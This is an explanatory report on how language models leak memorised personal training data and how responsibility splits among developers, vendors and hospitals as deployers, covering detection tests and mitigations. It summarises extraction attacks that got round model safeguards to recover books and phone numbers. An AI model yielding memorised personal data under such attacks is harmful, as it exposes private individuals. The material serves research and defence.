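# Dividing responsibility between AI developers and deployers when models leak personal training data

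## What a training data leak is and who is in the supply chain

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developer trains it on an enormous quantity of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to improve the predictions. Much of that text comes from the web, and a good deal of it is about people, including their addresses, phone numbers and sometimes illnesses. The parameters mostly store general patterns, but they occasionally store a passage so closely that the model can reproduce it. A training data leak happens when the model does this and reveals someone's private details to a stranger. Responsibility is hard to assign because often one company trains the model, another turns it into a product, and a third deploys the product.

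### Memorisation, regurgitation and extraction

People use "memorising" for several different events, and confusing them leads to mistakes in arguments about blame. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) distinguishes them for lawyers. Memorisation is the encoding of specific training data in a model's parameters, so that someone could reproduce an exact or nearly exact copy by whatever means. Regurgitation is an output that reproduces training data verbatim or nearly so, whether or not anyone sought it. Extraction is deliberately getting a model to output memorised training data.

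Suppose a forum post reads "Boat for sale, call Piet Aalders on 020 7946 0112", and a developer's training data include the post. If the finished model, given the words "call Piet Aalders on", assigns nearly all its probability to that number, the model has memorised it, even if nobody ever types those words. If a user asks for a sample boat advertisement and the output includes Aalders's name and number, that is regurgitation, even though the user wasn't looking for them. If someone hunting for the number types the start of the post repeatedly until the model completes it, that is extraction. Successful extraction always involves regurgitation.

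A little arithmetic shows how large the gap is between a memorised passage and a lucky guess. A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The chance of a whole passage is the product of the chances of its tokens:

p(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a model gives each correct token in a 20-token passage a probability of 0.99, it produces the whole passage about 82% of the time. If it gives each one 0.5, which is already a confident guess, the chance falls to about one in a million. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) applies this kind of measurement to books, calculating how probable a passage's exact continuation is given its opening. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, prompted Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with the fragment "Mr.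 and Mrs. Durs" and had it choose the most likely token at every step. The model continued with the text of the first Harry Potter novel, word for word.

A passage can also stay in a model's parameters without any user seeing it. Commercial products such as ChatGPT surround the model with software that processes prompts and filters outputs, and Lemley and Cooper point out that this software may hold back a memorised passage. Filtering does not change the parameters, so the passage remains in them. Even the people who build models generally cannot tell where a given piece of information is stored, so researchers mostly infer memorisation from what they can extract.

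Who is to blame for a leak depends partly on where the copying happens. In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft over reproduced articles, and OpenAI answered that such prompting was misuse and not typical activity. On that view, a user makes the copy by typing a manipulative prompt and so bears most of the responsibility. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that the passage must already have been in the parameters, that training put it there, and that an innocent user might trigger it too. They were writing about copyright, but their reply is, if anything, stronger for personal data, because a prompt cannot supply a phone number that the person typing it does not know. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, took a similar view in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which describes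 personal data as sometimes remaining "absorbed" in the parameters, from which people may obtain them on purpose or by accident.

### What resembles a leak and is something else

A model that has learned what biographies look like can invent a plausible one for almost any name. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of an AI that said an Oxford academic taught at Cambridge. Its *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* attributes such errors to the way models encode similarity between things. No document has leaked in such a case, but the person may still have a complaint, because the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) counts inaccurate, statistically inferred statements among the personal data that a model can give out.

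Other outputs are accurate and copied, but from somewhere other than the training data. Many products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database or the web for documents relevant to the request and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (Barberá, 2025), a report for the EDPB's expert programme, lists the risk that the search may return something confidential. Deleting a file from the database stops the assistant from fetching it again, whereas deleting a memorised document from the training set after training leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

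Chatbots may also repeat what a user typed last month if a memory feature has stored it. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disclosure*, distinguish this feature from memorisation. Someone can find and remove an entry in the feature's stored text, but a model's parameters have no such entries. If the company later trains a model on its users' chats, that text becomes training data too. Privacy International's *Large language models and data protection* therefore correctly names text entered by users, alongside scraped web pages, as a source of regurgitated personal data.

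Some incidents that headlines call AI data leaks are ordinary breaches. In October 2026, the outlet Cybernews found that a storage bucket belonging to the AI service 302.ai had exposed 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 AI chat logs, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026). Nobody has confirmed malicious access. Anyone who found the bucket could open the files, so no model had to reproduce them.

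Outsiders may be unable to tell these causes apart. *Klepetalniki razkrivajo zasebne telefonske številke*, in the Slovenian magazine Monitor, describes a Reddit user who got calls for about a month from strangers looking for a lawyer, a designer or a locksmith, reportedly because Google's generative AI had misdirected them. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (November 2026) describes a Spanish engineer who received at least eight such contacts in three months after both chatbots gave out his number as that of pharmacies and shops. The cause was still under investigation. The models may have memorised the number, search software may have picked it up from a web page, or the models may have generated a plausible number that happened to be his.

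### From developer to user

The developer trains the base model. A vendor between the developer and the customer fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a smaller, more specific dataset), builds a product on it, or does both. The deployer is the organisation that uses the finished product in its own work. The user is the person who interacts with the product, often an employee of the deployer. The person whose data is leaked need not be any of these and may never have heard of the companies involved.

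*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) also separates the fine-tuner from the integrator who embeds the model in an application. This distinction is useful when two firms do those jobs. One organisation can also fill several roles, as when a large technology company trains a model, builds a chatbot on it and uses the chatbot in its own offices.

Each party in the supply chain tends to know only its own part. The developer chose the training data but may never learn what a hospital does with the model. The hospital knows its patients and staff but usually can't see the training data. Barberá notes that firms between the two also often know nothing about what was in the original dataset. How much each party can see and change depends on how the model is supplied, and three arrangements are common.

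In hosted access, the model stays on the developer's or a cloud company's computers. Customers send text through a programming interface and receive text back. Some hosts also let customers fine-tune a model with their own data inside the host's environment, but customers never hold the weights. The host can log requests, add filters or replace the model quickly, and the customer has to rely on the host's account of most of what happens. Hospital researchers already use closed models of this kind. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* describes a test in which the team used structured prompts to have OpenAI's GPT-4 write summaries for 52 inpatient stays at Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust in London.

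With open-weight models, anyone can download the parameters and run them on their own machines, so control passes from the developer to the customer. The ICO stresses that a developer cannot take back a release, that others downstream may remove the security measures, and that publishing weights that contain personal data is itself a disclosure. Hospitals like this arrangement because patient records can stay on site. In a Swiss study, *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, researchers ran three open models locally on records from a large hospital, and a fine-tuned Mixtral 8×7B wrote better discharge notes than larger models that were only prompted. *Fine-tuning a local LLaMA-3 large language model* took the same approach to doctors' letters in radiation oncology. Fine-tuning on clinical notes can improve the letters, but it can also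 write patients' details into the parameters.

In the remaining arrangement, one company both develops and deploys the model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Responsibility is then easy to allocate, at least between companies, because the same firm chose the data, trained the model and runs the service. These arrangements are reference points on a scale. The ICO regards "open" and "closed" as a false dichotomy, because developers release different components on different terms.

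### The hospital case

A hospital uses an assistant that drafts discharge letters, the summaries doctors write when a patient goes home. A vendor built the assistant by fine-tuning a developer's model on clinical notes. A doctor opens a draft and finds another patient's name and diagnosis in it.

The case is hypothetical, but a similar system is already in use. The University Medical Center Hamburg-Eppendorf uses a system named ARGO to draft such letters from the patient's record for doctors to check and approve, and its makers trained the model on the hospital's own patient cases, according to heise online's *UKE*. The hospital wholly owns the vendor, IDM. ARGO has been running in Hamburg since 2024 and at a second hospital operator, Schön Klinik, since August 2026. IDM states that clinical data stay in the hospital, and that it trains only on data that a hospital has chosen to release and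 has first anonymised. A model trained on one hospital's patients can still draft letters for another's, so the person whose data leak into the hypothetical draft may never have been a patient at the hospital where it appears.

How the name and diagnosis got there decides almost everything that follows, and there are three variants.

| Variant | Where the passage was | How it reached the draft | Regurgitation? |
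|---|---|---|---|
| A | On the public web, and from there in the developer's training data | Through the parameters of the base model | Yes |
| B | In the clinical notes that the vendor used for fine-tuning | Through the parameters as the vendor altered them | Yes |
| C | In the hospital's live records | The assistant fetched it and added it to the prompt | No |

In variant A, a relative might have described the illness on a fundraising page that the developer's software later collected. Neither the vendor nor the hospital was involved. Variant C does not require memorisation, because the assistant might have opened the file of someone with the same surname. This could happen even if the model's training data contained no patient's details.

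Experiments support variant B. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports 3,192 instances of protected health information in 10,000 outputs of a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. This figure can't be read as a count of exposed patients, because 901 of the instances were names and the example given is a doctor's signature. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found more mixed results using real records from an orthopaedics department in Munich, including 26,306 German clinical reports. On real data, fine-tuning could even make dates and postal codes harder to extract than from the base model, but the risk for names persisted. A stray name in the draft is therefore quite believable under variant B, but it doesn't prove which variant occurred, because the doctor would see the same sentence in all three.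 Only tests on the model, the data and the system's logs can distinguish them.

Three bodies of law are relevant to that sentence. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law, protects the patient's data. An organisation's duties under it depend on who actually decides why and how the data is used, and national regulators enforce them. The GDPR applies to variant C as much as to A and B. The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates products. Teichmann likens its approach to product safety law, with duties for those who place models and systems on the market and for those who use them professionally. The third is civil liability, under which the patient sues for compensation and a court decides whether someone must pay and how much. The outcomes can differ. A vendor might meet its duties under the AI Act and still owe the patient money, and a regulator might fine a hospital without the patient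 receiving anything.

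## Finding out whether an output came from the training data

Applying those three bodies of law to the hospital's draft letter requires some account of how the other patient's name got into it. A developer can test for such leaks before releasing a model, and a hospital or regulator can investigate one after it happens. Both use much the same tests, which need the training data, the model's parameters or the record of what the assistant received and wrote. Usually no single organisation has all of these.

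### When a match counts as evidence

A model can write a sentence from its training data without having memorised it, because many sentences are predictable. For example, any competent model can produce "The patient was discharged home in good condition". Researchers therefore count only long matches, usually of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 English words. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared the training datasets with news articles too recent to be in them. Apart from direct quotations, they found no shared run longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that to 50 to be safe.

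Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how much the length of a matching output matters. They used OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data are public, and gave it the first 50 tokens of each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 passages written later. For continuations of 10 tokens, the model's most likely text matched the real text in 7.54% of the training passages. The false-positive rate, measured on the later passages, was 1.84%, so roughly a quarter of the apparent leaks were correct guesses. For continuations of 50 tokens, the model matched 0.74% of the training passages and only one of the later passages, which turned out to be in the training data.

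Text that the user supplied is no evidence either, since a chatbot will repeat a sentence on request whether or not it has seen it before. In September 2026, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) criticized a paper that had reported fine-tuned models reproducing up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper objected to the paper's counting of matches as short as five words and to its use of prompts that contained detailed summaries of the target passages, but accepts that some of its longer matches, of hundreds of words, are genuine. Prospective plaintiffs had been asking Cooper about the paper because they wanted to cite it in copyright suits. Anyone who sues over a privacy leak can expect the same two objections.

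The 50-token standard suits personal data badly. A name and a diagnosis may take up only six words, so applying the standard strictly would exclude almost every leak of the kind at issue here. But length is only a proxy for how unlikely a model is to produce the text by chance, and short strings can be unlikely too. Nasr and colleagues recovered from ChatGPT an exact bitcoin address and web addresses containing random codes, which a model has practically no chance of guessing. A hospital record number is similarly hard to guess. However, a model that drafts discharge letters could easily invent the combination of a common surname and "type 2 diabetes". The more ordinary the leaked details are, the more an investigator depends on finding the document they came from.

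### Tests before release

The cleanest test begins before training, when someone plants a marked string in the data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, give the example of a news provider that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. After training, a tester compares how probable the model finds the planted number with how probable it finds every other number that the provider might have drawn. If the model never saw the article, the planted number has no reason to rank above the rest. The chance of a false alarm is then at most

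k / N

where N is the number of possible strings and k is the lowest rank that the tester accepts as a hit. With a billion possible numbers and k = 1, that is one in a billion.

Running this test requires adding text before training and reading the model's probabilities afterwards. A developer can do both for the base model, and so can a vendor for its fine-tuning notes if it holds the weights. A hospital that supplies notes to a vendor could add a few invented patients with random record numbers, but it would probably need the vendor's help with the ranking, because hosted services often return only text.

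Planting text also shows how much exposure a model needs to memorise it. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, and inserted passages, chats and biographies, some of them up to 256 times. Memorisation depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the corpus, so a password that appeared once was memorised better in the small corpus than in the large one. If fine-tuning works similarly, which the experiment did not test, a discharge letter is more likely to be memorised among a vendor's few thousand notes than as a single page in a developer's web crawl.

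The standard test on existing data takes a 100-token passage from the training set, prompts the model with the first 50 tokens, and checks whether it outputs the other 50. Only someone who has the training data can do this thoroughly. The tester also needs the right version of the model, because training a model to behave as a chatbot hides much of what it has memorised. Nasr and colleagues prompted two models with the openings of 1,000 long passages that ChatGPT's model, gpt-3.5-turbo, had already output under attack. The chat model completed 3.5% of them, while gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a sister model that is not conversational, completed 75%.

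A developer that tests only its finished chatbot will therefore miss a lot of memorized text. Its results also may not hold for a version that a vendor has fine-tuned. Cooper describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service, and the model then reproduced pieces of New York Times articles from its earlier training. A vendor's fine-tuning can thus lead a model to output training text that the vendor never had.

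The third test before release is to generate a lot of text and search the whole training corpus for each piece of it. This catches leaks that nobody thought to look for. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) prompted three open models with the openings of training documents. Checking only for the true continuation of each document would have missed most of the copying. Between 9.0% and 13.6% of the outputs contained a run of at least 50 tokens from somewhere in the corpus, but only 1.0–2.2% contained the true continuation.

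Searching a model's full training data takes a lot of computing but is feasible. Barmina and colleagues spent 60,000 to 70,000 processor-hours indexing the roughly 6 trillion tokens behind OLMo 3, and the index takes up 52 terabytes. Access is the larger obstacle, since most developers, including most that release open weights, do not publish their training data. Outsiders can search a collection of web text instead, but this undercounts the outputs that came from the training data. Nasr and colleagues checked 494 ChatGPT outputs and found 70 in their nine-terabyte collection, compared with 150 through a manual web search.

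### Leakage rates and what they are percentages of

Published rates range from about one chat in a million to nearly an entire book. Much of the variation arises because studies use different denominators.

The first well-known attempt was in 2021, when Nicholas Carlini and colleagues prompted GPT-2 with short strings from the internet and searched for the outputs on Google by hand. According to Nasr and colleagues, Carlini's team verified about 600 training examples, or 0.00001% of the training data. This is a minimum, because the team could check only a limited number of outputs by hand.

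Nasr and colleagues automated the checking. They had nine open models with public training data generate a billion tokens each, and between 0.16% and 1.44% of those tokens were in 50-token runs copied from the training data. ChatGPT's chat model looked much safer under ordinary prompting, at 0.02%, but an attack that made it abandon its conversational style recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for $200 in fees. The researchers checked 15,000 outputs from the attack for personal information, and 16.9% contained memorised details such as phone numbers and email addresses. That figure is a poor guide to what ordinary users see.

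In this paper, 0.852% is the share of tokens generated by gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct that lay in 50-token runs found in the web collection. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) misreports the figure as an estimate that at least 0.852% of ChatGPT's training data can be extracted, and identifies the model as gpt-3.5-turbo. The share of output that is copied and the share of training data that can be extracted can differ greatly. A model that recited one licence agreement over and over would have a very high share of copied output while revealing very little of its training data.

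The strongest recent results come from books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied a short opening from each of thirteen books, asked for the rest, and counted only near-verbatim blocks of at least 100 words. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* they recovered the following:

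| Model | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation queries | Did they have to get round safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | about $120 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | about $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | about $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | about $1.37 | Yes |

These results come from single runs with settings that differed between models, and the researchers warn against reading them as a safety ranking. Most of their experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. As a control, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs, and the procedure failed on it. The models are now old, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat interface by the end of November 2025. The experiment shows that long memorised passages can be extracted from a commercial product despite its safeguards, but not that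 a patient's letter could be extracted as easily, because famous books appear many times in training data and most letters do not.

Deliberate extraction is also a poor guide to how often models copy training data by accident. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave commercial and open chat models ordinary tasks, such as writing a travel post or a tutorial. On average, 8–15% of the text consisted of strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared on the web. Fifty characters is less than a third of the length of the usual 50-token standard, so many of these matches are stock phrases. Long copies were much rarer, with about 2.5% of outputs containing a copied run of 100 characters and about 0.01% containing one of 1,000. Overlap rates were similar in nearly 73,000 real conversations from two public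 collections. People who did the same kinds of writing mostly copied less, apart from some plagiarised film reviews.

Barmina and colleagues improved on this by searching the models' actual training data. They generated 10,000 texts in each setting and counted those with a copied run of at least 50 tokens:

| What the model received | Texts with a long copied run |
|---|---|
| Everyday sentences | 0.4–0.9% |
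| Unseen sentences from subjects close to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| Nothing at all | 1.9–41.4% |

The last row is surprising, although the long copies there were mostly software licences, code and templates, with some rarer text. For the 7-billion-parameter model Comma, 6.6% of unprompted texts contained a long run of text that occurs only once in the training corpus, compared with 5.1% when the model was prompted with document openings. The study covered base models, before any chat training, so its rates do not transfer directly to a finished assistant. The second row is the most worrying for a hospital, because a discharge-letter assistant receives almost only text that resembles its fine-tuning notes.

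The low-end estimate comes from OpenAI's defence against the news publishers. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI told the court in October 2026 that its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or 0.00012%. *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) describes this rate as disputed. The figure is OpenAI's own and comes from a case about news articles. Even if the figure is accurate, a service that handles a billion chats would produce about 1,200 such outputs at that rate.

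### Why a small clean test proves little

A hospital trying out a new assistant might run a hundred test letters, find no stranger's details in them, and conclude that the assistant doesn't leak. A little probability shows why that is a mistake. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same request can give different answers. If one generation produces a particular passage with probability p, and each attempt is independent, then n generations produce it at least once with probability

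1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each query has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the passage, 100 queries will produce it about 1% of the time, and 10,000 similar queries about 63% of the time. A hospital that drafts 40 letters a day reaches 10,000 queries in 250 days. To have a 95% chance of seeing the passage during testing, it would need about 30,000 queries. A hundred clean results rule out, at 95% confidence, only leaks that happen more than about 3% of the time.

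The calculation is for one particular passage. If the model had memorised a hundred such passages, each just as likely to appear, a hundred queries would turn up at least one of them about 63% of the time. Small tests can therefore catch a model that leaks many passages, but they can't show that a given patient's data is safe. The test letters must also resemble real ones, because p depends on the prompt, and an assistant that leaks nothing on invented cases may leak when a real record resembles one in its fine-tuning notes.

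Someone with the weights can avoid most of this sampling by calculating p from the token probabilities in a single pass through the model. Cooper and colleagues did this for *The Da Vinci Code* and the open model Llama 3.1 70B. Using a later book by the same author for comparison, they judged that the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel, but only 12.3% would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some passages were so improbable that producing them at a thousand queries a second would take several times the age of the universe.

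So the developer can measure in one pass what a hospital with hosted access might need tens of thousands of queries to see. A deployer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can do the same calculation if it knows which passage to check. It can do this for its own patients, but not for a stranger whose letter was in the vendor's notes, because it has never seen that letter.

A contract or regulation that requires deployers to do "testing before use" provides little protection against rare leaks unless it also specifies how many queries to run, what kind of prompts to use, and who computes the probabilities.

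### Tracing a leak after it happens

When the doctor reports the draft, the hospital's most urgent job is to save the record. It needs the whole prompt as the model received it, including anything the software added, as well as the raw output and the exact model version. The hospital may hold only the finished letter. The vendor's software assembled the prompt, and if the model was accessed through a hosted service, the developer or cloud company may have its own copy for a limited time. These logs contain a lot of patient data and are probably scheduled for deletion, so the hospital should immediately ask everyone who may hold them to suspend deletion.

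The next step is to search the prompt for the leaked details. If the name is in a document that the assistant fetched, this is variant C, and the investigation of the model can usually stop there. The details may also be in the prompt because the doctor pasted them from another file or a memory feature supplied them from an earlier session. The search has to allow for misspellings, initials and reversed names, since a model may correct or reformat what it copies. This search takes little effort, and investigators should do it before considering memorisation.

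If the prompt did not contain the leaked data, investigators should search the fine-tuning notes next. The vendor has these notes, and there are few enough of them for an ordinary text search. If the vendor removed names before training, as IDM says it does in Hamburg, investigators should search both the original and the cleaned notes. A name that appears only in the originals cannot have come from the fine-tuning. A name that remains in the cleaned notes explains the leak and shows that the anonymisation failed. A hospital that supplied notes can search its own copies without asking anyone.

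The pre-training data come last because only the developer can search them, except for the few models with public corpora. A hospital can look for the source on the open web, but a page that exists now may not have been in the training data, and typing a patient's name and illness into a search engine is itself a disclosure. A match also may not lead to the original publisher. Zhang and colleagues point out that a published text influences what other people write. For example, a relative's fundraising page may have reached the model through a local newspaper that quoted it.

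Finally, investigators can test the model itself by rerunning the saved prompt, though by the formula above a leak with p = 1 in 10,000 has only about a 0.2% chance of reappearing in twenty reruns. Calculating the name's probability directly works better. The investigator measures the probability the model gives the leaked name in that sentence, then substitutes several hundred similarly common names that don't appear in the training data. If the real name scores far above all of them, good guessing is an unlikely explanation. Cooper and colleagues turn this kind of comparison into a formal test, in which the strongest result 999 substitutes can support is significance at the 1 in 1,000 level. The test depends on the substitutes being a fair match, which is harder to ensure for a real patient's name than for a planted number, because the name was not drawn at random.

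If only the fine-tuned version of a model leaks personal data, that is not enough to blame the vendor, because the data may have come from the base model's training. In the ChatGPT experiment that Cooper recounts, fine-tuning brought out text from the developer's own training data. Comparing the base and fine-tuned models shows which company's step made the leak appear, but only a search of the training data can show whose data leaked. In some cases, one company will have trained on the data and another will have made it leak.

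All of this depends on companies giving access to their records. In July 2026, the New York Times and other publishers asked a judge to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting ChatGPT logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and outputs for their work (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). Сизов's *OpenAI приховював докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (2026), a Ukrainian report, adds that OpenAI had argued that it could not run such searches or that they were too burdensome. The publishers allege that it already had a store of about 78 million anonymised conversations and a filter that logged copied output. If newspapers with large legal budgets have spent years on this, a single patient is unlikely to get a corpus searched without a regulator or a court order.

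### Membership inference

Someone who cannot get the training corpus searched may instead use a membership inference test, a statistical method that estimates whether a particular record was in a model's training data from how the model responds to it. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, and one of its datasets consisted of hospital discharges. The test relies on models' tendency to be more confident about records they were trained on. The strongest versions train many extra models, some with the record and some without, and compare the suspect model with each group.

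The results on language models are modest. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters to make the test as strong as possible. They scored it by AUC, the probability that the test ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training data. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The test never scored as high as 0.7 under realistic training conditions.

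Fine-tuned models, such as the vendor's, are not much easier to test. In one comparison in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026), the best test had an AUC of 0.72, and with false alarms held to 1% it recognised only about 5% of the training records. Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient's letter was among the notes. A positive result from that test would raise the probability to about 84%. A negative result would lower it only to about 49%, so it would be almost no evidence in the vendor's favour.

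Even the 84% is generous, because it assumes that the false-alarm rate is known. Researchers can measure that rate in a laboratory, where they choose the training data. Zhang and colleagues argue that it can't be known for a commercial model. Measuring it would mean retraining the model without the record. The usual shortcut is to test on documents written after the model was trained, but those differ from the training data in other ways too.

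Cooper and colleagues also rely on later documents, so the objection applies to them in principle, but it matters less. Their 50-token match results for training passages and later ones are so far apart that a modest difference between the two sets of documents would hardly change the conclusion. Membership scores for the two groups, however, overlap heavily, so a small bias can reverse the result. Zhang and colleagues themselves accept long verbatim extraction as proof of training, along with planted strings and watermarks.

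A verbatim match also ranks higher because a membership test concerns the training set, while the patient cares about the output. A letter might well have been among the vendor's notes even though the name in the draft came from a file the assistant had just opened. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how well membership tests worked on a text and how easily the model could be made to reproduce it.

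### The three variants under test

For the hospital's draft, the checks should come out as follows.

| Check | Who holds what it needs | Variant A: developer's web data | Variant B: vendor's notes | Variant C: live records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the full prompt | Hospital, vendor or host | Name absent | Name absent | Name present |
| Search the fine-tuning notes | Vendor, and any hospital that supplied notes | Absent | Present | Either |
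| Search the pre-training data | Developer | Present | Usually absent | Usually absent |
| Compare the name's probability with substitutes, leaving out any fetched file | Whoever has the weights | High, perhaps only after fine-tuning | High only after fine-tuning | Not unusual |

Variant C is the easiest to prove, and the hospital and its vendor can often do so together in an afternoon. Proving variant B requires the vendor's cooperation. If the vendor used the hospital's own notes, the same patient may also appear in the live records, and they then have to check the prompt to tell B from C.

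Confirming variant A requires the developer to search the training data. If the personal information is in neither the prompt nor the notes and the developer declines to search, the output could be either variant A or an invention. The source may never be established if the name and illness are both common. When both are rare, invention becomes hard to believe, and a regulator would have good reason to order the search.

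## Preventing leaks and what each party can do

Anyone who can search a collection of documents for a leaked name could also have deleted the name before training. The parties that can trace a leak are therefore mostly the same ones that can prevent it. The developer controls the web corpus, the vendor controls the fine-tuning notes, and the hospital controls its live records. Measures taken early in a model's life protect everything that people later build on it, but adding them afterwards requires retraining. Later measures are quick and easy to change, but most of them leave the memorised passage in the parameters and only try to stop the model from outputting it.

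### Removing personal data from the training text

Developers and vendors can remove personal data from text before training so that the model cannot memorise it. One program looks for strings with a recognisable form, such as phone numbers and email addresses, and another looks for names. The software then deletes each match or replaces it with a neutral placeholder.

Software that removes identifying details can miss some of them. If a vendor has 5,000 discharge letters with 20 identifying details in each, a program that catches 99% of them leaves 1,000 in the letters. Deciding what to remove is also harder for text from the open web. A developer cannot delete every name and number, because it wants its model to know who wrote which novel and what number reaches the emergency services.

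Deleting names also doesn't always hide the person. In the Hubble experiments, Wei and colleagues inserted chats under random usernames and gave each speaker an invented personality that showed in their lines. They then gave the model a description of one personality and ten usernames to choose from. At best, for chats repeated 64 times in training, it picked the right username 34% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A discharge letter without a name can similarly point to one patient if it mentions a rare illness, a village and an occupation. If the vendor deletes those details too, the model has little left to learn from about writing such letters.

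The hospital is best placed to find identifying details in the notes it supplies. It can look up each patient's name, date of birth and record number and search that patient's letters for those exact strings, whereas a vendor's software has to predict which words are names. The search would still miss misspellings and the names of relatives, but the hospital can do it before sharing the notes, without anyone else's cooperation.

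### Removing duplicates

Developers delete repeated documents from their corpora because repetition makes memorisation more likely. Wei's team measured the effect with invented biographies. When a biography appeared only 16 times in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, someone who already knew most of it could get the team's 8-billion-parameter model to supply the missing detail almost every time. Someone who knew only the name succeeded far less often.

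Software that looks for identical or nearly identical documents does not catch the same facts in different words. The team also trained models on reworded versions of the biographies, and these models still output the personal details. When the biographies were repeated many times, the larger of these models output the details from the name alone more often than a model trained on exact copies. If a fundraising page, a local newspaper and a parish newsletter all describe one patient's illness, deduplication will probably keep all three. It also does not protect text that occurs only once, and some of the long passages that Barmina and colleagues got from unprompted models were unique in the corpus.

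A larger corpus also reduces memorisation, as the Hubble experiments showed, and Feldman and colleagues offer a theoretical reason. They prove that, for several simple classification tasks, an accurate learner must retain more information about individual examples than the task itself requires. In one of these tasks, this extra information shrinks in proportion as the number of examples grows, and collecting more examples is the only way to reduce it without losing accuracy. They argue that language models have the same problem with rare subjects. If they are right, a model trained on clinical notes is less likely to memorise a letter about a common fracture than one about a disease with only two cases in the notes.

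The order of the data matters too. When Wei's team inserted the sensitive text only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised it. When they inserted it only in the last quarter, the model memorised more than if they had spread it throughout. Barmina's team found a much smaller benefit from later training. Their model was trained on 2 trillion tokens and then another 30 billion, mostly Danish, after which it reproduced long passages of the original corpus only modestly less often. The amounts probably explain the difference, since 30 billion is 1.5% of 2 trillion, whereas three-quarters of the training came after Wei's early text. A third of the additional text also came from the original corpus. A vendor's clinical notes are in the worst position because the collection is small and comes last in training.

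### Differentially private training

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the result of a computation. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set O of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

Here δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure, and ε (epsilon) sets how strict the limit is, with smaller values stricter. Suppose a model trained without a patient's letter would write that patient's name beside the illness in one draft in a million. If the developer adds the letter and trains with ε = 2, the chance can rise to at most about 7 in a million, because e² is about 7.4. With ε = 8, the ceiling is about 3,000 in a million. With ε = 16, the multiplier is almost 9 million, so the ceiling passes 100% and the guarantee no longer limits the chance. These are worst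 cases, and a model can leak much less than its ceiling allows.

*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes the usual method of private training. In ordinary training, each example changes the model's parameters. The private version limits how much any one example can change them and adds random noise to the combined change. The limit keeps an unusual example, such as a letter, from affecting the model much, and the noise hides whatever effect remains.

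When Google released VaultGemma in September 2025, it was the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. It has 1 billion parameters, while large open-weight models have hundreds of billions. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report in *VaultGemma* a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. They detected no memorisation when they ran the standard 50-token test on about a million training passages, whereas every ordinary Gemma model they compared showed some.

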